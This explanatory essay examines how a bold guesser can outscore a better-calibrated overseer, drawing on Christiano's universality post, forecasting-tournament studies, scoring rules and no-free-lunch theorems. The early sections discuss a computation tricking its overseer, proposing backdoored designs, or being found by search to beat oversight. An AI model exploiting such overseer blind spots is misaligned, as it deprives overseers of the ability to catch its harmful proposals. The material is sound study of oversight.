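# Epistemic luck: how a bold guesser can outperform a better-calibrated overseer

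## What is epistemic luck, and where does it enter the oversight of AI systems?

Epistemic luck is being right, or scoring better than someone else, for reasons that one's evidence and methods gave no grounds to expect. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. In AI safety research, it is a limit on oversight. A person, team or AI system that judges another AI system's proposals can reason well from sound beliefs and still score worse than a system that assumed something unlikely. Here, the overseer is the agent whose beliefs decide the matter, and the guesser is the agent whose forecasts or proposals are judged.

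Suppose an AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer proposes spending $60,000 on a stockpile because it assumes a supplier's factory will shut in the spring. The overseer checks the supplier's accounts and order book, finds no sign of trouble, and puts the chance of a shutdown at 2%. A shutdown would cost the manufacturer $500,000 without the stockpile and nothing with it. By the overseer's estimate, the expected saving (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. That is a sixth of the stockpile's price, so the overseer rejects the proposal. In April a river floods and the factory shuts. The stockpile would have left the manufacturer $440,000 better off, but nothing the overseer could see in the winter pointed to a flood.

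The agent in this story had put the chance of a shutdown at 90%. Here, a guesser is bold when its forecasts are more extreme than the overseer thinks the evidence supports.

### The exchange of 2019

The question of what an overseer can promise about such cases came up in January 2019, in the comments under a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the post, *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tried to define what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any computation somewhat simpler than itself. For example, the system might be a human judging a debate between two AIs, and the computation might be the training of a neural network, which might produce a plan to trick the judge. Christiano argued that if the system meets the definition, we do not expect the trick to work. He granted that this falls short of knowing the trick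 will fail, but he thought it was enough. In his view, people worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for that expectation has dealt with the problem that motivated the work.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, asked whether "expect" here meant a probability above one half. Christiano replied that he meant something much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. The computation should have no expected advantage over its overseer in finding an attack. If it proposes a computer with a backdoor that an attacker could really use, the overseer should know about the backdoor too. If it is attempting an attack that the overseer cannot detect, the attempt alone should not be evidence that harm will follow.

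In the same reply, which also addressed Dai's doubts about trusting a standpoint that knows less than one's own, Christiano conceded that, from a suitably advanced perspective, the computation will obviously trick the overseer some of the time. It will get "epistemically lucky" by making an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right.

Suppose the backdoor opens to one of 10,000 four-digit codes, and neither the agent nor the overseer has any information about which. If an agent stakes its plan on 4071, the overseer gives it a one in 10,000 chance of being right. An overseer that accepts the design because its benefits outweigh so small a risk has made no error of reasoning, but the code may still be 4071. Selection makes the problem worse, because among 10,000 agents that each stake their plan on a different code, one is certain to be right. Christiano acknowledges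 in his post that someone who searches through many computations may well find one that tricks the overseer. His remedy is to require the overseer to meet the same condition against the whole process, including the search.

One might hope for an overseer so well informed that luck never tells against it. Christiano considered the obvious definition, on which one set of beliefs is better informed than another if it is more accurate about every quantity, and rejected it as unachievable. Even a reasoner who differs from another only in having learned one more true fact will almost certainly move the wrong way on some question. A doctor who learns, correctly, that a patient smokes will raise the probability of lung disease, and will do so for patients whose lungs are sound. An overseer that knows everything the agent knows, and more besides, will therefore still do worse than the agent on some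 questions. (The definition Christiano settled on compares two sets of beliefs from a third, stated point of view.)

### Luck in the philosophers' sense

The term has a longer history in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player called Dylan who has to name the top card of a freshly shuffled 32-card deck. He likes jacks, comes to believe that the card is the jack of hearts, and is right. He had a 1 in 32 chance of being right, and nobody would say that he knew what the card was.

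Dylan had no reason for his belief, but a person can have a good reason and still be lucky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes a case from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around the year 770. On a hot day, some travellers see what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water there under a rock. Their belief was true and they had grounds for it, but those grounds had nothing to do with the water. Such cases are now called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous in 1963 when he used two of them to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

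An overseer assessing Dylan need only notice that he has no reason. But an overseer that understands mirages will examine the travellers' reason, find it bad, and put the chance of water low. It will be wrong about the water even though it judged the reasoning correctly. The purchasing agent would be in the travellers' position if it had misread the supplier's balance sheet and concluded from it that the supplier would soon go bankrupt. A careful overseer would have found the mistake and rejected a true conclusion because of it.

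Epistemologists mostly ask whether a luckily true belief can count as knowledge, and until this century almost all of them agreed that it cannot. One way to rule out luck is to demand evidence that guarantees the belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly any belief about the world would then count as knowledge. Overseers face a similar problem. If an overseer gives an assumption a 2% chance of being true, a guesser who relies on it could get lucky, and an honest overseer can seldom put that chance at zero. But the stockpile would have protected the manufacturer whether or not the agent knew about the flood, so an overseer has to care about lucky successes that an epistemologist can set aside because they aren't knowledge.

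Stoutenburg argues in *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck* that an event is lucky for someone, to some degree, when it matters to that person and the person's evidence did not guarantee it. An event with a probability of 0.95 on the evidence is a little lucky, and one with a probability of 0.1 is very lucky. The same event can be luckier relative to one person's evidence than to another's, so a claim about luck is not definitely true or false until it specifies whose evidence is meant. Relative to the evidence of the overseer, who put the flood at 2%, the agent was extremely lucky. Relative to the evidence of a hydrologist who had put it at 70%, the agent was much less lucky. The agent's own confidence of 90% does not reduce the luck, because Stoutenburg's probabilities measure what the evidence supports, and an agent can be sure of something its evidence does not support.

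Another of Stoutenburg's examples resembles the case of the guesser. A quiz-show contestant who can barely tell a seagull from a sparrow gets ornithology as the topic, guesses at every question and wins. The prize goes to whoever gives the most right answers, so the guesser may well have beaten people who knew something about birds.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Epistemic luck* uses the phrase in one other sense, which is easy to confuse with these. It discusses the fact that you would hold different beliefs if certain events in your life had gone differently, and how you should react to that. Here the luck is in how a person came by their beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true.

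### Three ways to beat an overseer

When an agent's forecast turns out better than its overseer's, there are three quite different things that may have happened.

The agent may have known more than the overseer, or worked out more from the same data. Perhaps it had read a river authority's report that the overseer never saw, or run a flood model that the overseer lacked the computing power to run. Neither is epistemic luck, though both can look like it to the overseer. If the agent found the report by accident, it had what epistemologists call evidential luck, which is luck in having the evidence. They distinguish this from veritic luck, which is luck that a belief is true given the evidence one has. Only veritic luck means that the agent was guessing. For Steglich-Petersen, whether an event is lucky for an agent depends on whether the agent was in a position to know that it would occur.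 By that test, an agent with a sound flood model was not lucky when the factory shut.

A second possibility is that the agent's starting assumptions happened to suit the world. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees the data in question. Every agent needs some such starting point, because data alone do not settle which generalisation to draw from them. Ten years without a shutdown fit "this factory never shuts" and "this factory shuts every eleventh year" equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. For a Bayesian, who learns by revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the inductive bias is the prior. An agent whose prior strongly favoured the eleven-year cycle would have confidently forecast the shutdown from the same records that led the overseer to give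 it a probability of 2%.

Whether to call that luck depends on where the prior came from. If nothing connects it to how factories behave, the agent was lucky to have it. If developers trained the agent on the histories of thousands of suppliers, the prior is a store of earlier evidence, and the success should be classed as knowledge. Hill (2023), in *Against epistemic accounts of luck*, offers a counterexample to Stoutenburg's account in which someone's evidence is a poor guide to how chancy an event is. Roger buys one of a million lottery tickets, and his friends secretly rig the draw so that he is certain to win. On Roger's evidence the win is a huge stroke of luck, but Hill argues that it involves little or no luck because it was never a matter of chance. An agent whose developers have built the right assumption into it is in a similar position. It may be unable to give any reason for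 the assumption, and the assumption may look silly to an overseer who does not know how the developers made the agent, but the agent does not succeed by accident. Stoutenburg can reply that Roger is lucky from his own standpoint but not from that of his friends. This reply works for oversight if one remembers that the overseer may be the one who lacks the relevant information.

The remaining possibility is chance. Suppose 2% was the right estimate given everything anyone could have known in the winter, but the agent said 90% anyway and the river then rose. This is luck on both Stoutenburg's account and Hill's.

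A single forecast and its outcome do not show which of these took place. Christiano's post describes two computations that give identical answers, one because it does a great deal of work to estimate them and the other because someone hard-coded the result. A reasonable observer might trust the hard work but not the wild guess, even when the guess is correct. That trust depends on how the computation reaches its answer, which an overseer cannot judge if it sees only the answer.

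### Keeping score, and what "weaker" means

Calibration is the simplest standard for comparing forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. A calibrated overseer that dismisses fifty assumptions, giving each a 2% chance of being true, should expect about one of them to be true. If none turned out to be true over many hundreds of such cases, that would suggest 2% was too high.

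Calibration measures honesty about uncertainty and says little about how much a forecaster knows. If one supplier in fifty shuts each year, an overseer that says 2% for every supplier is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which one it will be. Scoring rules take account of both. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Two of them are in common use, and with both a lower score is better:

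- Squared error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not.
- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, in units called nats. A forecast of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it does not.

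Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8. Stating 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, which is worse, so squared error is proper in this example. Squared error and log loss differ in how they treat extreme forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability 0 to something that then happens, its squared error is 1, but its log loss is infinite.

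An overseer that loses to a guesser can be weaker in more than one sense. It can have less computing power, in which case the guesser may foresee consequences that the overseer cannot work out. But a guesser can get lucky without this advantage. In Christiano's setting, the computation being judged can get lucky even though the overseer is slightly more powerful. The overseer can also have a prior that fits the world less well, which may be nobody's fault if no evidence favoured the better prior beforehand.

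The overseer may simply be more cautious than the guesser. Suppose the overseer gives an event a 60% chance, the guesser gives it 95%, and it happens. The guesser scores much better, with a log loss of 0.05 nats against the overseer's 0.51. But if such events happen 60% of the time and both keep giving the same forecasts, the overseer's expected loss is 0.67 nats per forecast and the guesser's is 1.23.

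## How can a worse forecaster beat a better one?

The guesser that assigns 95% to events with a 60% chance does worse than the overseer in the long run because it knows nothing that the overseer doesn't. If it knew more, it could exaggerate just as much and still do better.

In a town where it rains on half of all days, the overseer forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every morning. It is perfectly calibrated, and its squared error is 0.25 every day. The guesser always forecasts either 0.95 or 0.05, and each forecast is on the right side of 0.5 on 80% of the days it is given. Its squared error is 0.0025 on those days and 0.9025 on the others, for an average of 0.1825. The guesser is miscalibrated, because rain falls on only 80% of the days to which it gives 0.95. It still beats the overseer, and will keep doing so as long as it can tell wet days from dry ones 80% of the time, so its advantage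 comes from knowledge rather than luck.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a squared-error score into parts that keep honesty about uncertainty separate from knowledge. Put all the days with the same forecast into one group, and note how often it rained in each group. Then:

average squared error = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

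Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall frequency of rain, so it is the same for every forecaster. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's forecast and its frequency of rain, averaged over all days. Resolution is the squared gap between a group's frequency of rain and the overall frequency, also averaged over all days. It is large when the frequency of rain differs a lot between groups. A forecaster who gives every day the same number has only one group, so their resolution is zero.

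| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guesser | 0.25 | (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225 | (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The formula follows from the average squared error in each group of days. If the forecast is *f* and it rains on a fraction *r* of the days, that error is *r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*², which simplifies to *r*(1 − *r*) + (*f* − *r*)². The second term is the calibration error. The first, averaged over the groups, equals uncertainty minus resolution. For the guesser, that average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which equals the uncertainty of 0.25 minus the resolution of 0.09.

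So exaggeration worsens the guesser's score by 0.0225 a day, while its knowledge of the weather improves the score by four times as much. An overseer with a long enough record of the guesser's forecasts could read each 0.95 as 0.8 and each 0.05 as 0.2, and score 0.16.

How much a guesser can exaggerate and still beat the overseer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, this guesser could say 1 and 0 and still win, with an average loss of 0.2. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. At 0.95 and 0.05, the guesser's average log loss is 0.64 nats, still below the overseer's 0.69, but at 0.99 and 0.01 it rises to 0.93.

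### Winning by chance

If the guesser knows nothing about the weather and tosses a coin each morning to choose between 0.95 and 0.05, its expected squared error is 0.4525 a day, far worse than the overseer's 0.25. Over a five-day week, though, it beats the overseer if it is right on at least four days, which happens in 19% of weeks.

Over 100 days, such a crude guesser has almost no chance, but one that exaggerates less has a much better chance. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) considers a contest of 100 questions about events that each have a true probability of 0.5. Each contestant's score is the sum of their squared errors, and the lower score wins. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 every time and scores exactly 25. Another contestant says 0.4 or 0.6 at random, scoring 0.16 on a question if the forecast leans towards what happens and 0.36 if it leans away, so their expected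 total is 26.

The chance of an upset is easy to work out. The two possible scores lie 0.1 either side of their mean, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is 0.1 for one question. It grows with the square root of the number of questions, which makes it 1.0 for the whole contest. The random contestant's expected total is therefore only one standard deviation worse than perfection. If this contestant leans the right way on *k* questions, the total is 36 − 0.2*k*, which is below 25 when *k* is 56 or more. A fair coin comes up heads at least 56 times in 100 tosses with probability 13.6%, or about one time in seven. There is a further 4.8% chance of a tie at exactly 55. (Aldous gives a standard deviation of 0.98 and about a 15% chance of winning, which is close.)

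Small errors do little harm in this kind of contest. If the true probabilities are all 0.5, a contestant who says 0.5 plus or minus *d* on 100 questions has an expected penalty of 100*d*² points, with a standard deviation of 10*d*. As *d* shrinks, the penalty shrinks much faster than the spread. A contestant who says 0.49 or 0.51 at random expects to lose by a hundredth of a point and beats the perfect forecaster 46% of the time. One who says 0.3 or 0.7 expects to lose by four points and wins less than 2% of the time. Aldous contrasts this with sport, where a mistake usually hurts and only rarely helps. A forecast of 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 is as likely to help as to hurt. Compared with a forecast of 0.5, it gains 0.09 points if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't.

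### Three hundred contestants

With more contestants, the perfect forecaster does much worse because it has to beat the luckiest of them. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each. Each contestant had a fixed error size, and these were evenly spaced from 0, for a perfect forecaster, to 0.3. On a question with true probability *p*, a contestant with error size 0.1 answered *p* + 0.1 or *p* − 0.1 at random, with answers cut off at 0 and 1.

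In one-on-one contests on these questions, the more accurate forecaster usually won. The perfect forecaster beat an opponent with an error size of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments, and one with an error size of 0.2 in 99%. But when all 300 forecasters competed together, the most accurate never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

The best contestants give almost identical forecasts and so get almost identical scores, which means that together they have about the same chance of winning as a single contestant. The many contestants around 100th place do slightly worse on average, but their forecasts differ from one another. By chance, a few of them will have erred towards the actual outcome on most of the questions. In the simpler contest where every event has a probability of 0.5, Aldous expects the winner among 300 contestants to score about 23, two points better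 than a perfect forecaster can.

The paradox weakens when nobody is close to perfect. Aldous raised the range of error sizes in steps, to 0.05–0.35, then 0.1–0.4, then 0.15–0.45. Better forecasters soon became more likely to win than worse ones, although the very best still won less often than one might expect. The paradox weakens partly because the penalty depends on the square of the error. Raising the error size from 0 to 0.1 adds about one point to the penalty over 100 questions, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 adds about four. Aldous cautiously concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only when the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities.

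This is a problem for anyone using such a contest to choose an AI system. A developer who ran 300 agents through the first of these tournaments and kept only the top scorer would discard the best-informed agents.

Aldous also tried other kinds of error. The effect was stronger when each error was drawn from a continuous range instead of having a fixed size. In another version, half of the contestants always guessed too high and half too low. One of the more accurate contestants then tended to win when about as many events happened as the probabilities implied, but a more biased one sometimes won when many more or many fewer happened.

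In most of these simulations, however, each contestant's errors are independent of everyone else's, which Aldous considers one of the model's more serious weaknesses. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If 300 people share most of their mistakes, there are far fewer than 300 independent chances for someone to win by luck. Aldous also quotes research on forecasting tournaments whose organisers moved each year's top performers into elite teams. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate two years in a row, which would be surprising if they had mostly been lucky, although working in teams may also have helped them. Skill therefore probably matters more in real tournaments than in the first simulation.

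The same effect occurs outside forecasting. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which each firm's performance is a random draw from a bell curve. Firms differ in their average and in their spread. As the number of competitors grows, the top firm is increasingly likely to be the one with the widest spread, whatever its average. Suppose a steady firm has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while an erratic firm has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The steady firm does better most of the time. But in a crowded industry, finishing first might take a result above 3, which the erratic firm achieves 2.3% of the time and the steady firm only 0.13%.

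### Counting hits

Aldous's contestants are judged on every question, but outside tournaments, people often judge forecasters by the surprising events they foresaw. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, explains the idea behind their formal model. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who takes everything into account seldom predicts one. Forecasters who overreact to a signal predict extremes more often, so they correctly predict more of those that occur.

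Suppose the sales of new products, measured in standard deviations from the average, follow a bell curve. A market test gives each product's true sales plus a random error with the same spread. The best forecast is half the test result, because on average half of any deviation in the test is error. A careful forecaster halves the result, and an overreacting forecaster uses it unchanged. A product counts as a hit if its sales are more than two standard deviations above average, which is true of 2.3% of products.

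| | Careful | Overreacting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of hits predicted | 6% | 63% |
| Share of predicted hits that come true | 61% | 18% |

Both forecasters have the same information. The one who overreacts predicts ten times as many of the hits, so anyone who remembers only the hits will think that forecaster is more perceptive.

Denrell and Fang report that data from two laboratory experiments agree with their model. Denrell (2013) discussed the experiments in a *Harvard Business Review* interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. He said that people remember those whose wild bets pay off, but that these bettors are on average the worst predictors. Personality also seemed to affect who made wild predictions in the laboratory.

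Denrell and Fang took their field data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. The survey asked roughly 50 economists about inflation, unemployment and similar quantities, and they used the predictions from July 2002 to July 2005, according to the *Boston Globe*, as quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

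Denrell gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data. Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low, and credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The blog Daily Speculations criticises the study for covering only three years, which is a short time. It also objects to how Denrell and Fang measured success. They found a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's record on extreme outcomes and the forecaster's average error, and the blog argues that some such correlation would arise by chance, since people who often stray far from the consensus will have large errors. This objection has some merit, because when the consensus is usually roughly right, frequent bold forecasts will produce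 both more hits and more error, almost as a matter of arithmetic. But it does little to weaken Denrell and Fang's conclusion, because they are making much the same point about what a hit is worth as evidence.

Denrell's claim in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is too strong as a general rule. The guesser in the rainy town makes only bold forecasts, and most of them succeed because of what it knows. The *Wall Street Journal* data suggest that few economists between 2002 and 2005 were in that position.

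A forecaster with a large average error can also be worth listening to. In the market-test example, 18% of the overreacting forecaster's predicted hits come true. If an agent's warnings of factory shutdowns were that reliable, the manufacturer should act on them, because a $60,000 stockpile that prevents a $500,000 loss is worth buying whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 12%. But the careful forecaster has the same information and could give the same 18% if asked for a probability instead of a single best guess, so the manufacturer doesn't need the overreacting one.

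A worse forecaster is even more likely to look better if forecasts are reviewed only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch et al., 2015) shows that even the most skilful forecasts available will then look bad when the events are hard to predict. Suppose that 2 suppliers out of 100 shut down. The overseer had given each supplier a 2% chance of shutting down, and the guesser had given each 90%. If the manufacturer looks back only at the two shutdowns, the overseer's average squared error is 0.96 and the guesser's is 0.01. Over all 100 suppliers, the overseer's is 0.02 and the guesser's is 0.79.

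A forecaster who expects this kind of review has a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells all its strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the forecaster had predicted it. A forecaster who always warns of extreme demand looks good on such days, and nobody checks the forecasts on ordinary ones. The paper also shows that grouping forecasts by what happened afterwards biases the evaluation, even if one looks at every group. Grouping them by what the forecaster predicted, as a calibration test does, avoids this bias.

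### Prizes for first place

A contest can use a proper scoring rule for every question and still reward exaggeration if only the winner gets a prize. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But as Lichtendahl and Winkler pointed out in 2007, a contestant in a winner-take-all contest wants the best chance of beating everyone else, rather than the best expected score.

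Suppose 100 people compete on a single question, whether it will rain tomorrow, and all of them believe the chance is 60%. If they all say 0.6, they tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. A contestant who says 1 instead has a 60% chance of winning outright, because they win if it rains. The bold answer raises that contestant's expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize doesn't depend on expected squared error.

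*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which contestants estimate a quantity that varies far more than their estimates do. The contestant with the most extreme estimate on the correct side wins, so a contestant can win almost half the time by guessing just beyond everyone else on one side. Every contestant has the same incentive, so a contest in which everyone reports honestly is not stable.

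A longer tournament can reduce the problem but does not reliably remove it. The forum post *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* notes that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that, contrary to common belief, contestants do not necessarily become roughly truthful as events are added, however many there are.

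These incentives may reach beyond formal contests. Denrell says that he and Fang chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions, unlike television pundits who need an audience. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which uses the same newspaper's panel, cites work suggesting that professional forecasters may have incentives to be more extreme than accuracy alone would justify. An AI agent could acquire a habit of exaggerating without wanting a prize. If a developer repeatedly picks the top scorer from a large group of agents and builds the next group from it, the process favours exaggeration whenever exaggeration wins.

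Witkowski and co-authors proposed a remedy that makes honest forecasting the best strategy again. The organisers hold a lottery on each event, and a contestant with a better score gets a better chance of winning it. Exaggerating in the hope of a lucky win no longer helps, because the lotteries add more luck than any contestant could create by distorting a forecast. But the extra luck also hides skill. Frongillo and co-authors showed that with *n* contestants, the number of events this method needs to find the best one grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, compared with log *n* under ordinary scoring with honest contestants. Going from 100 contestants to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of events by 15 with the lotteries and by 1.5 without them. Frongillo and co-authors offered a compromise that needs far fewer events than the lotteries but leaves contestants only approximately honest.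 Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either method.

Their own proposal, WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), tries to reduce the luck instead. In their preferred version, the organisers score each contestant as follows:

1. They rank all the other contestants by squared error against what actually happened.
2. They average the forecasts of the best of these on each question. In the authors' data, the top 5% or so worked best.
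3. They score the contestant by the squared distance from that average, and not from the outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05 and happens anyway. Under ordinary scoring, a good forecaster who said 0.06 gets a squared error of 0.88, while a guesser who said 0.9 without any good reason gets 0.01. Under WOMAC, if the best of the other forecasters averaged 0.04, the good forecaster's error is 0.0004 and the guesser's is 0.74.

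Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them with both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, then measured the forecasters' ordinary squared error on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted those errors substantially better than ordinary scores did.

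Old data cannot show whether contestants would be more honest if they knew about the method in advance. The paper proves, under certain assumptions about what contestants believe, that honesty is an equilibrium (no one gains by being dishonest if the others are honest) when organisers score forecasts against the true probabilities. The proof does not cover WOMAC itself, which has to estimate those probabilities from the forecasts.

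WOMAC has another drawback for an overseer. It takes away the credit for both lucky and well-informed disagreements with the best of the other forecasters. If only one agent had read the river authority's report and forecast the flood, its score would suffer because its forecast was far from the others' average. The method works best when several good forecasters have roughly the same information, but an overseer may be relying on an agent precisely because it has information that nobody else has.

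### AI systems and professionals in 2026

Human and AI forecasters received two different rankings in the summer of 2026. The Metaculus Cup, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is open to both people and AI systems and has new topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led with 661 points on 20 August, before the summer Cup had closed. Two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots were fourth and fifth. (De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.) When the Cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before.

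In a separate comparison that Metaculus ran the same summer, a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. When Wilson ranked the bots and professionals individually, professionals took the first four places.

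So AI systems came first and second in one ranking and no higher than fifth in the other. Differences in the questions and the human competitors may explain some of this. Luck may too, since winning an open contest takes luck as well as skill. In a team of ten, one member's lucky errors tend to cancel out another's unlucky ones, so the team comparison is the better guide to how good AI forecasters are in general. But its result depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

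The best evidence that the leading bots have skill is how much they have improved. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team was 20.03 points per question behind the professionals, a statistically significant gap. It was 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind that summer. The change between spring and summer is too small to be meaningful, but the improvement since 2025 is large, has lasted for two seasons and involves a whole team, so luck is a poor explanation for it. Luck could much more easily explain laertes's 40-point lead over the next contestant in August.

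## Can one learner be better than another on every problem?

Aldous's perfect forecaster loses tournaments only because of chance in the outcomes. An overseer can also lose because the guesser's starting assumptions suit the world better than the overseer's do. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for a large class of problems, no learning method does at least as well as every other in every possible world, so the overseer cannot avoid this second kind of loss by adopting one.

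In these supervised learning problems, a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of other inputs. The target function is the rule that gives every input its correct label. Wolpert counted a learner's errors only on inputs it had not seen in training, and averaged them over all possible target functions, giving each the same weight. By this measure, every learner has the same error. With two possible labels, that error is one half, the same as a coin toss. Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

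### Four kinds of factory

Suppose that factories are either old or new, and stand either beside a river or away from it. That makes four kinds of factory, which are the inputs. The label is 1 if factories of that kind stay open through the spring and 0 if they shut. The training data cover the two kinds away from the river, and both have the label 1. The overseer predicts 1 for the two riverside kinds as well, and the guesser predicts 0 for both. Four target functions fit the data:

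| Old, riverside | New, riverside | Overseer's errors | Guesser's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

Each learner wins once, and they tie twice. A third learner that predicted 1 for old riverside factories and 0 for new ones would also average one error. For any unseen input, half of the remaining target functions label it 1 and half label it 0, so any prediction is right for exactly half of them. The same argument works for any number of inputs and any training data that leave some inputs out.

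Hearing the right answer after each prediction does not help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how breakfast was on earlier days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes three correct predictions in 1 of the histories, two in 3 of them, one in 3 and none in 1. The methods therefore all have the same spread of results, and so the same average.

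Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between learners, tests them on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the most. Wolpert concluded that the two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all targets. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, or to construct targets on which it wins. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

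Many guarantees in learning theory seem to conflict with this. A typical one fixes the target and limits the chance that randomly drawn training data will mislead the learner. Wolpert objects that an overseer knows the data but not the target, so the calculation should fix the data and treat the target as uncertain. He also points out that many of these guarantees count errors on all inputs, including those the learner has already seen. He showed that, without some assumption about the target, a low error rate on unseen inputs is not made probable by the combination of a low training error rate, a large training set and a learner with little freedom to fit arbitrary patterns.

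### When forecasts are probabilities

In the factory example both agents make flat predictions, and the score is a count of errors. The result changes if they state probabilities and a proper scoring rule judges them. Suppose the overseer gives each riverside kind a 0.5 chance of staying open, while the guesser gives 0.9 to one of the two labels. Over all targets, the guesser's favoured label is right half the time. Their average scores per input are:

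| | Overseer (0.5) | Guesser (0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, in nats | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The guesser's log loss is 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.20. In general, a forecaster that gives probability *q* to the label 1 has an average log loss of −½ ln(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is lowest when *q* is 0.5. A forecaster that hedges therefore has a lower average log loss than a bold one, even when every target has the same weight.

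The tie under absolute error, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention in a footnote, shows that stating probabilities is not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Absolute error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. It is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance minimises expected error by forecasting 100%. The hedger has an advantage under log loss and squared error because they penalise a large miss more than proportionally.

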